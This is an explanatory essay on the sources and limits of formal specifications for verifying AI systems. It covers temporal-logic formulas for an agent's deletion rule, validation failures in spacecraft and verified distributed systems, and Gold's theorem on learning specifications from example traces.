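# Where the formal specifications for verifying AI behavior would come from

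## Formal specifications and their possible sources

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers rely on it when designing integrated circuits and have used it widely to find bugs and security holes in software. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property the system should have, and outputs whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the verifier typically also provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

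A formal specification states, in a language with exact meaning, which behaviors of a system are acceptable. A proof shows only that the system meets this specification, so a system can pass verification and still do damage if the specification leaves out something people care about. Good specifications are hard to write even in fields where verification has succeeded, and Seshia and colleagues expect them to be harder to write for AI. For example, the vision module of a self-driving car has to tell people from other objects, but nobody has an exact definition of what a person looks like to give the verifier. Anyone who wants proofs about AI behavior therefore needs to explain where the specifications would come from.

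### From an English rule to a formula

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on a computer by running commands and calling other software. Suppose its owner gives it one rule, that it must not delete anything without prior approval. Checking the rule requires first defining what counts as the agent's behavior. The usual choice is a trace, a recorded sequence of a system's events or states over time. A short trace might be: list the files, ask for approval, receive approval, delete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan in this way, as a finite sequence of actions, and defines a safety property as a formula that the resulting trace either satisfies or violates.

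Such formulas are most often in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for stating the order in which events must or must not occur along a trace. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977. LTL starts from simple facts that are true or false at each step, here *approve* (a person gives approval at this step) and *delete* (the agent deletes something at this step). It joins them with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and adds operators over time:

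- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- X p, "next p": p holds at the following step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

The formula G(delete → approve) would misstate the owner's rule, because it requires the approval to happen at the same step as the deletion. The same form works for a similar rule that Dantas and colleagues give, G(¬auth → ¬access), which forbids access to data whenever the agent is not logged in. It works there because the agent can stay logged in over many steps, while an approval happens at only one.

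A better attempt is ¬delete U approve, "no deletion until approval". It sounds like the English, but the operator U also requires that the approval eventually arrives. An agent that never asks for approval and never deletes anything would violate the formula, which is absurd. The remedy is a weaker operator, W, under which the awaited event may never come. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, defines p W q as G p ∨ (p U q): either p holds forever, or it holds until q. In the catalogue, "S precedes P" is ¬P W S, so the owner's rule becomes

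¬delete W approve

Rules about responses use "eventually." For example, G(request → F answer) means that every request for approval gets an answer at some later point.

LTL deals in steps and in facts that are true or false, which suits file operations. A car's speed and position vary continuously. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to real-valued signals. Its basic facts are numerical thresholds, and its temporal operators carry time windows. With meters and seconds as the units, and numbers chosen only for illustration, a rule about following distance could be

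G₀₋₆₀ (gap < 10 → F₀₋₂ (gap ≥ 10))

A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) can require that, at every moment of the first 60 seconds, if the gap to the car ahead is under 10 meters, it must return to at least 10 meters within 2 seconds. STL can also assign a trace a number, called its robustness, that measures by how much the trace satisfies or violates the formula.

### Verification, validation and two ways to be wrong

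Suppose a verifier proves that every trace the agent can produce satisfies ¬delete W approve. The owner approves the deletion of one old log file. The agent deletes it, then deletes the family photographs. The trace still satisfies the formula, which only forbids deletions before the first approval. The verification was correct, because it showed that the system meets its specification. But nobody had validated the specification, which means finding out whether it says what people want.

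Verifying code against a specification and validating the specification itself call for different evidence. For verification, *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: tests, which cover finitely many inputs; runtime checks, which catch a violation when it occurs; and proofs, which cover every possible input. Validation has no comparable methods, because a specification can be checked only against the user's intent, which "exists only in the user's head" (Lahiri, 2026).

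A specification can miss that intent by being too strict and rejecting some correct behavior, which makes it unsound, or by being too weak and accepting some incorrect behavior, which makes it incomplete. ("Sound" has another meaning for verification tools, where a sound tool never certifies a system that breaks its specification.) Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a formula that accepts all traces is sound and one that rejects all traces is complete, but neither formula is useful.

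The owner's formula is too weak, as the photographs show. Adding G(delete → X(¬delete W approve)) protects the photographs by requiring a fresh approval between any two deletions, but it makes the specification too strict. If the owner approves the deletion of two files in one sitting and the agent then deletes both, the new formula rejects the trace. It also rejects any trace that ends in a deletion, even an approved one, because the standard reading of X on a finite trace requires a next step. Using a separate formula for each file f, ¬delete(f) W approve(f), avoids both faults. But if the owner approves the deletion of a file in March and creates a new file with the same name in June, the old approval also covers the new file. Only the owner can decide whether that is acceptable.

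Experienced readers miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a program that should return the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the common elements. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixed the specification.

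An automated check found the fault by measuring the specification's soundness and completeness against a set of tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. The specification is sound relative to the tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, the check replaces the correct outputs with altered ones and counts the fraction that the specification rejects. The result depends on the quality of the tests and alterations. A specification may accept a handful of correct pairs and still reject correct behavior elsewhere, and the altered outputs need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Someone who knows what the program is for must still supply the correct outputs.

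### Cheap proofs

For most of the history of formal verification, writing the proof was a large part of the work. Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that the best-known mathematics projects in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. Fortnow wrote it the day after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully formulated in Lean. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed in October 2026 with a Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT.

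Proofs about AI agents have not become easier to the same degree. Dantas and colleagues found that current systems verify agent plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task can take more than 100. But as proofs become easier, more of the remaining difficulty lies in stating what to prove, as the mathematical results already show. The main worry about those results is usually that Lean might be verifying "a theorem different than what was intended" (Computational Complexity, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026), and seldom that Lean has a bug.

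Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how a related mismatch arises between a written proof and its Lean version. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean correctly verified the theorem, but this was no evidence for the argument they had supplied. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work they found a subtler difference, where one estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, but object to treating it as a check of the written proof.

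Someone still has to validate the formal statement by reading it and comparing it with the intended one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did this for the October result and found that the Lean statement is correct, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. Validation is easier in mathematics because specialists share definitions of nearly every term in the statement, while they have no shared definitions of "approval", "harm" or "safe driving".

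### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "Guaranteed Safe AI" for a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components.

The first is a world model, a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's outputs change it. Without one, a verifier can only check rules about the system's inputs and outputs. The deletion rule is one of these, since a log of commands and approvals is enough to test it. "Never destroy data that someone will need" is a rule about outcomes, so checking it requires a description of who uses which files and what happens when those files disappear. The framework requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. The model must also represent both uncertainty that people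 can express as probabilities and uncertainty for which nobody knows the probabilities.

The second ingredient is a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Engineers train many AI systems with reward functions, which score outcomes, sometimes without an upper limit. A safety specification must instead be something a system can satisfy completely, at which point the pressure to optimize stops. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

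The third component is the verifier, which produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure. How well it applies to reality depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a system obeys its specification for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then one can expect the system to obey the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent. Even a full proof can therefore give a weak guarantee, and the calculation also assumes that the specification is right.

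### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues place the ways of obtaining a safety specification on a scale from 0 to 7. They define the levels in general terms. For a chatbot or a car, the levels would mean roughly the following.

| Level | Source of the specification | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A company trains a chatbot and releases it without stating what would count as unsafe. |
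| 1 | Human judges, going by intuition | A panel reads the chatbot's replies, or rides in the car, and says whether they seem safe. |
| 2 | Natural language, which an opaque AI system interprets | The developer writes "never give harmful advice", and a second model decides whether each reply complies. |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Engineers require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. |
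| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying some concepts | A formula requires the car to stop for pedestrians, and a neural network determines what a pedestrian is. |
| 5 | Formulas that AI composes from parts, with people auditing every part | AI drafts a formal traffic code for the car, and engineers read and approve each rule. |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Experts write a formal definition of harm, and of what it is to cause it, that covers anything the chatbot might be asked. |
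| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | One specification would serve for the chatbot, the car and any other system. |

The order reflects how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded, not how difficult it is. Level 7 ranks highest even though it is plainly the hardest to reach.

Specifications quickly become harder to write for a system like the chatbot. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who receives it and on what happens afterwards, so a formal version of "never give harmful advice" needs a very detailed world model. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Developers can fall back on a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as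 a list of forbidden topics, and it may track harm well in ordinary use. But more capable systems need more accurate specifications, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that stand-ins tend to stop tracking what they were chosen to measure once a system optimizes for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Cars are somewhat easier, because engineers can specify the behavior of the whole vehicle without specifying each part. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible to write a specification for an AI component whose task is a version of the Turing test, in which it must behave indistinguishably from a person. They therefore recommend specifying what the complete system must do. For example, a requirement to keep a minimum distance from any object is precise and doesn't depend on a definition of a pedestrian. Some of the difficulty remains, because proving that the car meets this requirement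 depends on a world model that describes what its sensors detect and miss. For a fuller specification of driving, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", which is a set of rules, each in whatever formalism suits it, with an ordering for cases where rules conflict. A smaller core of rules would apply when the car leaves the conditions for which its designers modeled it.

Even the deletion rule can change levels. It belongs at Level 3 if *approve* means clicking a particular button. If the owner can approve in a chat message ("fine, get rid of the old stuff"), a neural network has to decide which messages count, and the rule moves to Level 4. The formula and proof are unchanged, but the proof now holds for whatever the network classifies as approval.

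For Levels 3 to 6, the formulas can come from four sources. People can write them by hand, as Levels 3 and 6 assume. Programs can mine them from existing software, assuming that code in use mostly does what its developers wanted. Algorithms can infer them from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or another competent agent performing a task. Language models can translate people's statements of what they want into formulas, a task that Lahiri calls intent formalization. The last three methods could spare people the writing, but reaching Level 5 still requires someone to read the resulting formulas and judge whether they are right.

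## Records of errors in written requirements

Some of the most detailed records of errors in handwritten specifications come from spacecraft projects. Engineers wrote most of these specifications in English. A formal language would have made them more precise, but it couldn't have supplied requirements that nobody thought of, and missing requirements account for a large share of the errors.

### Spacecraft in testing

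Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo) were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

Lutz traced faults in the program back to human mistakes, such as misunderstanding how two components exchange data. Lutz then traced those mistakes to weaknesses in the development process that made them likely, such as poor communication between the systems engineers and the programmers.

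Behavioral faults, in which a function was present but didn't meet its requirements, made up 52 percent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo. In other cases the program left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or used the wrong value for a limit or condition. Wrong values were especially dangerous, since 73 percent were safety-related. The remaining faults lay in the interfaces between components. A later paper, *Specification and analysis of system level inter-component communication*, cites Lutz for the figure that 20 to 35 percent of the safety-related errors involved interfaces between software and hardware.

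Safety-related interface faults came mostly from poor communication between teams. The other kinds of fault arose mainly because developers had failed to recognize or understand the requirements. Missing written requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related functional faults as other functional faults.

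Lutz recommended adding formal specifications to the English ones. The formal specifications would help with imprecision, and a verifier could then catch many behavioral faults, but it could not catch missing requirements.

### Requirements that people discovered after launch

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski (2003), both of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied problems that remained after testing, using 189 reports of highly critical anomalies on seven spacecraft in flight. Operators file such a report whenever a spacecraft behaves differently from what they expected, even if the software has met every written requirement, so the reports include failures of validation as well as verification.

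Forty-four of the reports led to a change in the spacecraft's onboard software. Fifteen of these changed only the code, nine changed the design logic, and eleven added a new requirement. None of the eleven corrected an earlier requirement.

Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, for example, a debris outflow temporarily blinded the instruments that determine its position, and engineers added requirements so that the software could cope if this happened again. The other four made up for hardware that had failed or underperformed. In one case, the software had correctly switched off a broken component, but engineers realized that its two spares might fail in a worse way and that the software would then need to switch the least damaged component back on.

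A verifier using the launch requirements would have had nothing to check in these eleven cases. Lutz and Mikulski take the absence of corrected requirements as a sign that testing is good at removing wrong ones, but they are less hopeful about missing ones. They recommend more thorough analysis of hazards and fault scenarios, but find it hard to see how a better development process could have prevented these changes. Learning specifications from recorded behavior wouldn't obviously help either, because a rare event may not appear in any recording until it does damage.

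*Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), by the same authors, adds 326 reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and counts the cases in which people learned something new about the requirements.

| What people discovered | What they changed | Rover tests (326 reports) | Seven spacecraft in flight (189 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement | The software | 35 | 11 |
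| An unexpected interaction between requirements | The operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding of an existing requirement | The documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding of an existing requirement | Nothing | 22 | 4 |
| Total | | 65 | 25 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the flight reports cover only critical anomalies and the rover reports cover all of them.

Specifications recovered from software can miss requirements introduced through changes to operating procedures. On one spacecraft, a problem occurred when two streams of data arrived at once, and the remedy was to instruct operators to send only one at a time. That requirement exists only in the operators' procedures, so nobody could recover it by reading the code.

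In 27 of the 65 rover cases, the software was right and the testers had misunderstood what it should do. One tester expected a component to reject any commands sent while it was off, but it carried them out when it restarted, as required. One report from flight arose partly because "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover. A person's surprise is therefore only weak evidence of a fault in the specification, since sometimes the person has forgotten or never knew the reason for a requirement.

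Failure handling causes similar trouble outside aerospace. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes analyzing a payment system with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations. The authors found seven gaps, all in failure handling, though they reclassified one after a later experiment. In two recorded runs, the software charged $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked them as paid. This happened because of partial authorization, a feature that lets a payment go through for less than the full amount.

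### Errors in formally verified systems

The spacecraft records don't show whether a formal specification with a proof would have fared better. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that cooperate over a network. Its core is a protocol, the rules the computers follow to keep their data consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

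"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing. Two were in the specifications, three were in the verification tools, and the other 11 were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. More than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the protocols themselves. A sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

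They attribute this difference to verification adding a second line of defense. A verified component can break a verified property only if a programmer makes a mistake and an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. This is a good argument for writing even imperfect formal specifications, though three research prototypes are a small sample.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's algorithms depended on a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. In the terms of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, these were errors in the world model, so even a perfect safety specification would not have prevented the failures.

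In one of the two specification bugs, IronFleet's specification omitted a requirement that its code met. The requirement was that the server carry out a request only once, even if the client sends it again after getting no reply. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for duplicates by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on a simple counter to leave it at any value.

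IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They already knew that the specification left out the requirement, and they didn't consider it part of linearizability, the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to say so. Researchers had studied linearizability for decades, and two groups of specialists still disagreed about what it covers.

A useful test of a specification's completeness is to break the program on purpose and check whether the proof then fails. This resembles the check that Lahiri describes, except that it alters the program instead of its outputs. It can be slow. When Fonseca and colleagues automated it with random alterations, rediscovering the IronFleet fault took an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another.

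### Formulas that pass vacuously

In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. A formula of this form can therefore hold simply because its trigger never occurs, and it is then said to pass vacuously. Suppose the owner of the file-deleting agent adds a rule about failed backups:

G(backup_failed → (¬delete W approve))

Suppose a formula represents the requirement that, after a failed backup, the agent may not delete anything until a person approves. Suppose also that the backup program logs failures as *error*, so *backup_failed* is never true. Every trace then satisfies the formula, and a verifier would report success even if a backup failed and the agent deleted the only copy of the family photographs without approval.

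The owner can detect this problem by replacing the part after the arrow with "false", which gives G(backup_failed → false), and running the verifier again. If this formula also passes, the trigger never occurs and the original rule had no effect. That isn't always a mistake, because the designers may have modeled a system in which backups never fail. The owner then has to ask whether that model is realistic.

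Fonseca and colleagues found a second, closely related specification bug in one of Chapar's example programs, which handles photo uploads. The program should have checked that anyone who can see a post announcing a new photo can also see the photo. Instead, if the post read "Uploaded", the program asserted that the post wasn't empty, an assertion that could never fail. The developers had written *post* where they needed *photo*, and no other assertion made the intended check.

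### Recent audits

Benchmarks for AI-written verified code are a new source of formal specifications to audit. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examines one such benchmark in Lean and lists 80 entries with faulty reference specifications. One specification has a condition that holds vacuously, so a program can pass by returning an empty output. Another sets no requirement on the length of the result, so it accepts a wrong list.

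A third entry is meant to define the median of a list, the middle value when the numbers are in order. For lists of even length, however, it uses the midpoint of the smallest and largest values. A single careful example would have exposed the error. The median of 1, 2, 3, 10 is 2.5, but the specification requires 5.5, so it is both too strict and too weak, rejecting the right answer and accepting a wrong one.

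*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark, with 2,705 specifications for 43 software projects. Language models drafted or translated the specifications, and people reviewed every one, but the reviewers still missed several errors in the specifications and reference programs. To catch such errors, the benchmark lets AI agents submit a machine-checked proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference program is wrong. This works well for specifications that are too strict, but agents are unlikely to submit a proof against one that is too weak, because it only makes their task easier.

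Published research has similar slips. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding a human error in an earlier verification study.

### Errors that nobody counts

These figures include only errors that somebody found. People tend to notice a specification that is too strict, because correct programs fail to meet it. A specification that is too weak can go unnoticed for years if the program behaves well anyway, as IronFleet's did. The records therefore probably understate how often specifications are too weak. They also don't give error rates for spacecraft requirements, because the studies count faults and anomalies but not the requirements that were right.

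Organizations sometimes weaken specifications deliberately. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) considers an organization that adopts a specification that its existing code violates. The proof fails, and the organization can either fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Under pressure to release a product, it may weaken the specification, which is hard to detect afterwards because it looks like ordinary engineering judgment. The article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code. It also warns about mistakes in trust boundaries, which separate the parts of a system that may rely on each other from those that may not. If the specification misplaces a boundary, a verifier will prove that the program misplaces it in the same way.

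Leveson, an MIT professor who has studied spacecraft accidents, found that official reports often don't explain why people made the errors they describe. Nearly all of the evidence comes from spacecraft, infrastructure and small test programs. Specifications for a chatbot could be worse because the subject is vaguer. They could also be better in some respects, because developers can revise them after release far more easily than engineers can reprogram a spacecraft near Jupiter.

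### Systems with no specification to write down

Counting errors in a specification also assumes that a correct version exists. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the research company Galois, doubts that one exists for most software. Dodds has long experience with successful verification, including the proofs about parsers, cryptography and communication protocols described in *Proofs in the Wild* (2024). In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds argues that verifying a system is "merely expensive" once it has a good formal specification, but that few systems have one and nobody could write one for many of them.

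The main example is PDF, the document format. Galois spent several years formalizing it in a project for DARPA, the US defense research agency. PDF has a well-maintained standard, many programs that read it and a vast number of example files, but it was still hard to formalize. People blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly followed the standard and some were clearly malformed to attack the reader. Most were in neither group, and nobody could say whether they were valid.

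The specification Galois ended up with described neither what real PDF readers do nor what its authors thought readers should do. Mining a specification from existing readers would have the same problem, since different readers would yield different specifications.

Dodds's clients, when asked whether a specification should allow some behavior, often reply that they have never thought about the situation. Lahiri describes intent as existing only in the user's head, but these clients had not yet formed part of theirs. Any method of obtaining specifications, by hand or by machine, would have to help such people decide what they want.

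Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, sees the same difficulty but is less pessimistic. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne gives the example of a program that should "distinguish parks from birds." A person can learn the difference from a few pictures, but a formal specification would have to define both concepts. Wayne also says that experts work out suitable specifications all the time, and that a useful one can be modest. For a writing program that keeps old versions of a book, it would be useful to prove even that the program never deletes chapters at random.

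Dodds lists five features that the most useful formal specifications tend to have. Specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) naturally have these features, and these systems are also the best-known successes of formal verification. The table applies the five features to two rules for AI systems.

| Mark | "Delete nothing without approval" | "Never give harmful advice" |
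|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | Yes, if approval means clicking a particular button | No, since nobody has a mathematical definition of harm |
| Easy to reason about | Fairly, although plausible versions of the formula have gaps | No, since the effect depends on each recipient's circumstances |
| Encapsulated, with a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it | Yes, since a log of commands and approvals is enough to check it | No, since the harm happens later and elsewhere |
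| Broadly agreed upon | Yes, since only the owner has to agree | No, since people disagree about borderline cases |
| Stable under change | Partly, since a new tool that overwrites files raises the question of what counts as deletion | No, since medical knowledge, laws and users all change |

Rules about which commands an agent may run have most of these features, so they are reasonable candidates for formal specification. Rules about the effects of what an AI system tells people have none of them, and are worse candidates than PDF, which at least had a written standard. Which rules are good candidates may change as tools improve. Dodds notes that compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to develop.

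Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. One way forward may be to build on the partial specifications that developers already write willingly, such as test cases. A test case states what a program should do with a particular input. It is useful immediately and takes little effort to write, but it covers only that input, so somebody still has to work out the general rule from a limited number of examples.

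## Mathematical limits on learning a specification from examples

Suppose the owner of the file-deleting agent saves two traces of good behavior and asks a program to find the rule behind them. The traces are "approve, delete" and "approve, delete, approve, delete". At least three rules fit both:

- **Anything goes.** Every trace is acceptable.
- **Approve once.** Some approval precedes any deletion: ¬delete W approve.
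- **Approve each.** Each deletion has its own approval: (¬delete W approve) ∧ G(delete → ¬X(¬approve U delete)).

The symbol ∧ means "and". The second half of the approve-each formula forbids another deletion until a new approval arrives. It accepts traces that end in a deletion, because ¬X, unlike X, is true at the last step.

| Rule | approve, delete | approve, delete, approve, delete | approve, delete, delete | delete |
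|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Approve once | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Approve each | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The three rules differ on whether "approve, delete, delete" is allowed, and that is the sequence that occurred with the family photographs. All three would still fit a thousand more traces that alternate between approvals and deletions.

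### Four statements of the mining problem

Specification mining means automatically inferring a specification from a program's code or recorded runs. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) states the task formally four times, making it easier each time the previous version turns out to be impossible.

The problem starts with a set of recorded traces, some of which may contain errors, and no labels to show which. The task is to find a finite-state automaton that generates exactly the correct traces. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. The task is impossible because the set of correct traces could be anything, including a set that no program can list.

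Ammons and colleagues therefore require the correct traces to form a regular language, a set that some finite-state automaton generates. Even simple programs break this requirement. One of their examples allocates memory for n items and later frees all n, and an automaton with a fixed number of states can't check that the two counts match for every n. To get around this, they cut each trace into "scenarios" that follow only a few objects, and give those objects standard names. For a single item, the scenario is always "allocate, free". Writing a separate formula for each file, ¬delete(f) W approve(f), likewise follows one object at a time.

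In the second statement, the goal is to learn the correct scenarios, which are now regular, from examples that are still unlabelled and may still contain errors. Any collection of scenarios could then be the training set for any specification, so there is "no basis on which to choose" one. The owner's two traces could both be errors, and the true rule could be that the agent must never delete anything.

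In the third statement, the examples contain no errors. The learner receives an endless sequence of correct scenarios in which every correct scenario appears at least once, and it makes a new guess after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right automaton, even if it cannot detect that it has. This standard, called identification in the limit, is generous, but E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can meet it for the regular languages.

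The fourth statement replaces exact identification with probabilities, and it belongs with the other ways around Gold's theorem below.

### Gold's theorem

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that adapts easily to the deleting agent. Let L₁ contain only the trace "approve, delete". Let L₂ also contain "approve, delete, approve, delete", and let Lₙ contain every trace that repeats this pair one to n times. Lₙ corresponds to a rule that allows the agent at most n deletions per session, each with its own approval. L∞ contains the traces with any number of repetitions, so it corresponds to the same rule without a limit on deletions.

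Suppose a teacher tries to fool the learner. The teacher repeats the one trace in L₁ until the learner guesses L₁, then shows the traces in L₂ until the learner guesses L₂, and so on. If the learner never guesses Lₙ at stage n, the teacher shows the traces in Lₙ forever, and the learner fails to identify Lₙ. If the learner guesses correctly at every stage, the teacher ends up showing it every trace in L∞, but the learner fails to identify L∞ because it changes its guess infinitely often. Every learner therefore fails on at least one of these languages.

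"Language Identification in the Limit" (Gold, 1967) proves that no learner can identify every language in a class from correct examples alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The regular languages are such a class, so no learner can identify every regular language this way. LTL formulas over finite traces can also express all finite languages and some infinite ones, so the theorem applies to learning LTL from correct traces.

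Johnson points out that this holds whatever the learner's memory, strategy or biases. For example, a learner that prefers simple rules might guess L∞ early, but it would then be wrong whenever there is a cap, since no correct trace can reveal one. Johnson also explains that the difficulty comes from candidate languages that contain one another, not from complicated languages, as is commonly believed. Any single language, however complicated, can be learned by a learner that always guesses it, and an infinite collection in which no two languages share a sentence is learnable too. The owner's three rules do contain one another: every trace that satisfies "approve each" also satisfies "approve once", and "anything goes" accepts all traces.

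Ignoring caps like "at most 17 deletions", which may seem artificial, isn't enough to make learning possible in general. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) presents a version of the proof without finite languages. Its candidates are arithmetic progressions of integers, some extending upwards from a starting point and others extending in both directions. The teacher reveals a growing block of consecutive integers and moves its lower end down whenever the learner guesses a starting point.

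Their main result, which is more encouraging, is that for any list of infinite candidate languages, an algorithm can eventually produce new strings that all belong to the true language, even where identifying that language is impossible. By analogy, an agent might learn to behave acceptably without anyone ever finding the rule. But it may do so by staying within a narrow part of what is allowed. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for collections of languages that aren't identifiable, no generator that builds its output one token at a time can learn both to avoid errors and to cover the whole language. Such a cautious agent could be useful, but a verifier would still have no specification to check it against.

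### Ways around the limit, and their price

**Fewer candidates.** Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from correct examples. As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, each language must have a finite "tell-tale" set of examples, and no candidate that is a proper subset of the language may contain the whole set. L∞ has no such set, because any finite set of its traces is also contained in some smaller Lₙ.

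Every finite collection passes the test. If the owner's three rules were the only candidates, the learner could start with approve each, switch to approve once on seeing "approve, delete, delete", and switch to anything goes on seeing an unapproved deletion. It would end up with the right rule if all the traces were correct, but a single accidental deletion in the recordings would lead it to conclude that anything goes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that no fixed number of examples is enough even with two candidates, since the example that separates them may come arbitrarily late. A catalogue of common patterns, filled in with a finite list of events, gives a finite collection of this kind, but it may not include the rule the owner wants.

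A prior over formulas assigns each formula a probability before any examples arrive. It can encode a preference for short formulas, or for patterns that engineers use often. Combined with an assumption about how people collect the traces, it can also favor strict rules. If the rule allowed everything, a thousand traces in which every deletion has its own approval would be very unlikely. But this reasoning works only if the traces are a fair sample of everything the rule allows. An owner who always deletes one file at a time would produce the same thousand traces under any of the three rules.

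**Negative examples.** Gold also proved that labelled examples of both correct and incorrect behavior are enough to identify any language in a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a list. The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with every label so far. Some label will eventually contradict each wrong language listed before the right one. LTL formulas can be listed from shortest to longest, so a learner that always picks the shortest formula consistent with the labels will eventually be right.

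This requires someone to supply the bad traces and eventually label every kind of behavior. Recordings of a well-behaved agent contain few violations, and nobody wants to cause real harm, such as destroying photographs, to record one. People can write bad traces by hand, but only for violations they think of. Spacecraft engineers, for example, didn't anticipate the debris outflow that blinded their instruments.

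Labels and recordings can also be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) presents a method that looks for the smallest formula that fits good and bad traces, which faulty sensors may have corrupted. The method considers every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k true-or-false entries, and it lets the formula misclassify a fraction κ of these groups of traces. If a recording tracks two facts over 100 steps, k = 2 allows 20,101 versions of it. Someone has to choose k and κ, and the choice matters because with k = 1, a recording of "approve, delete" could come from a deletion that nobody approved.

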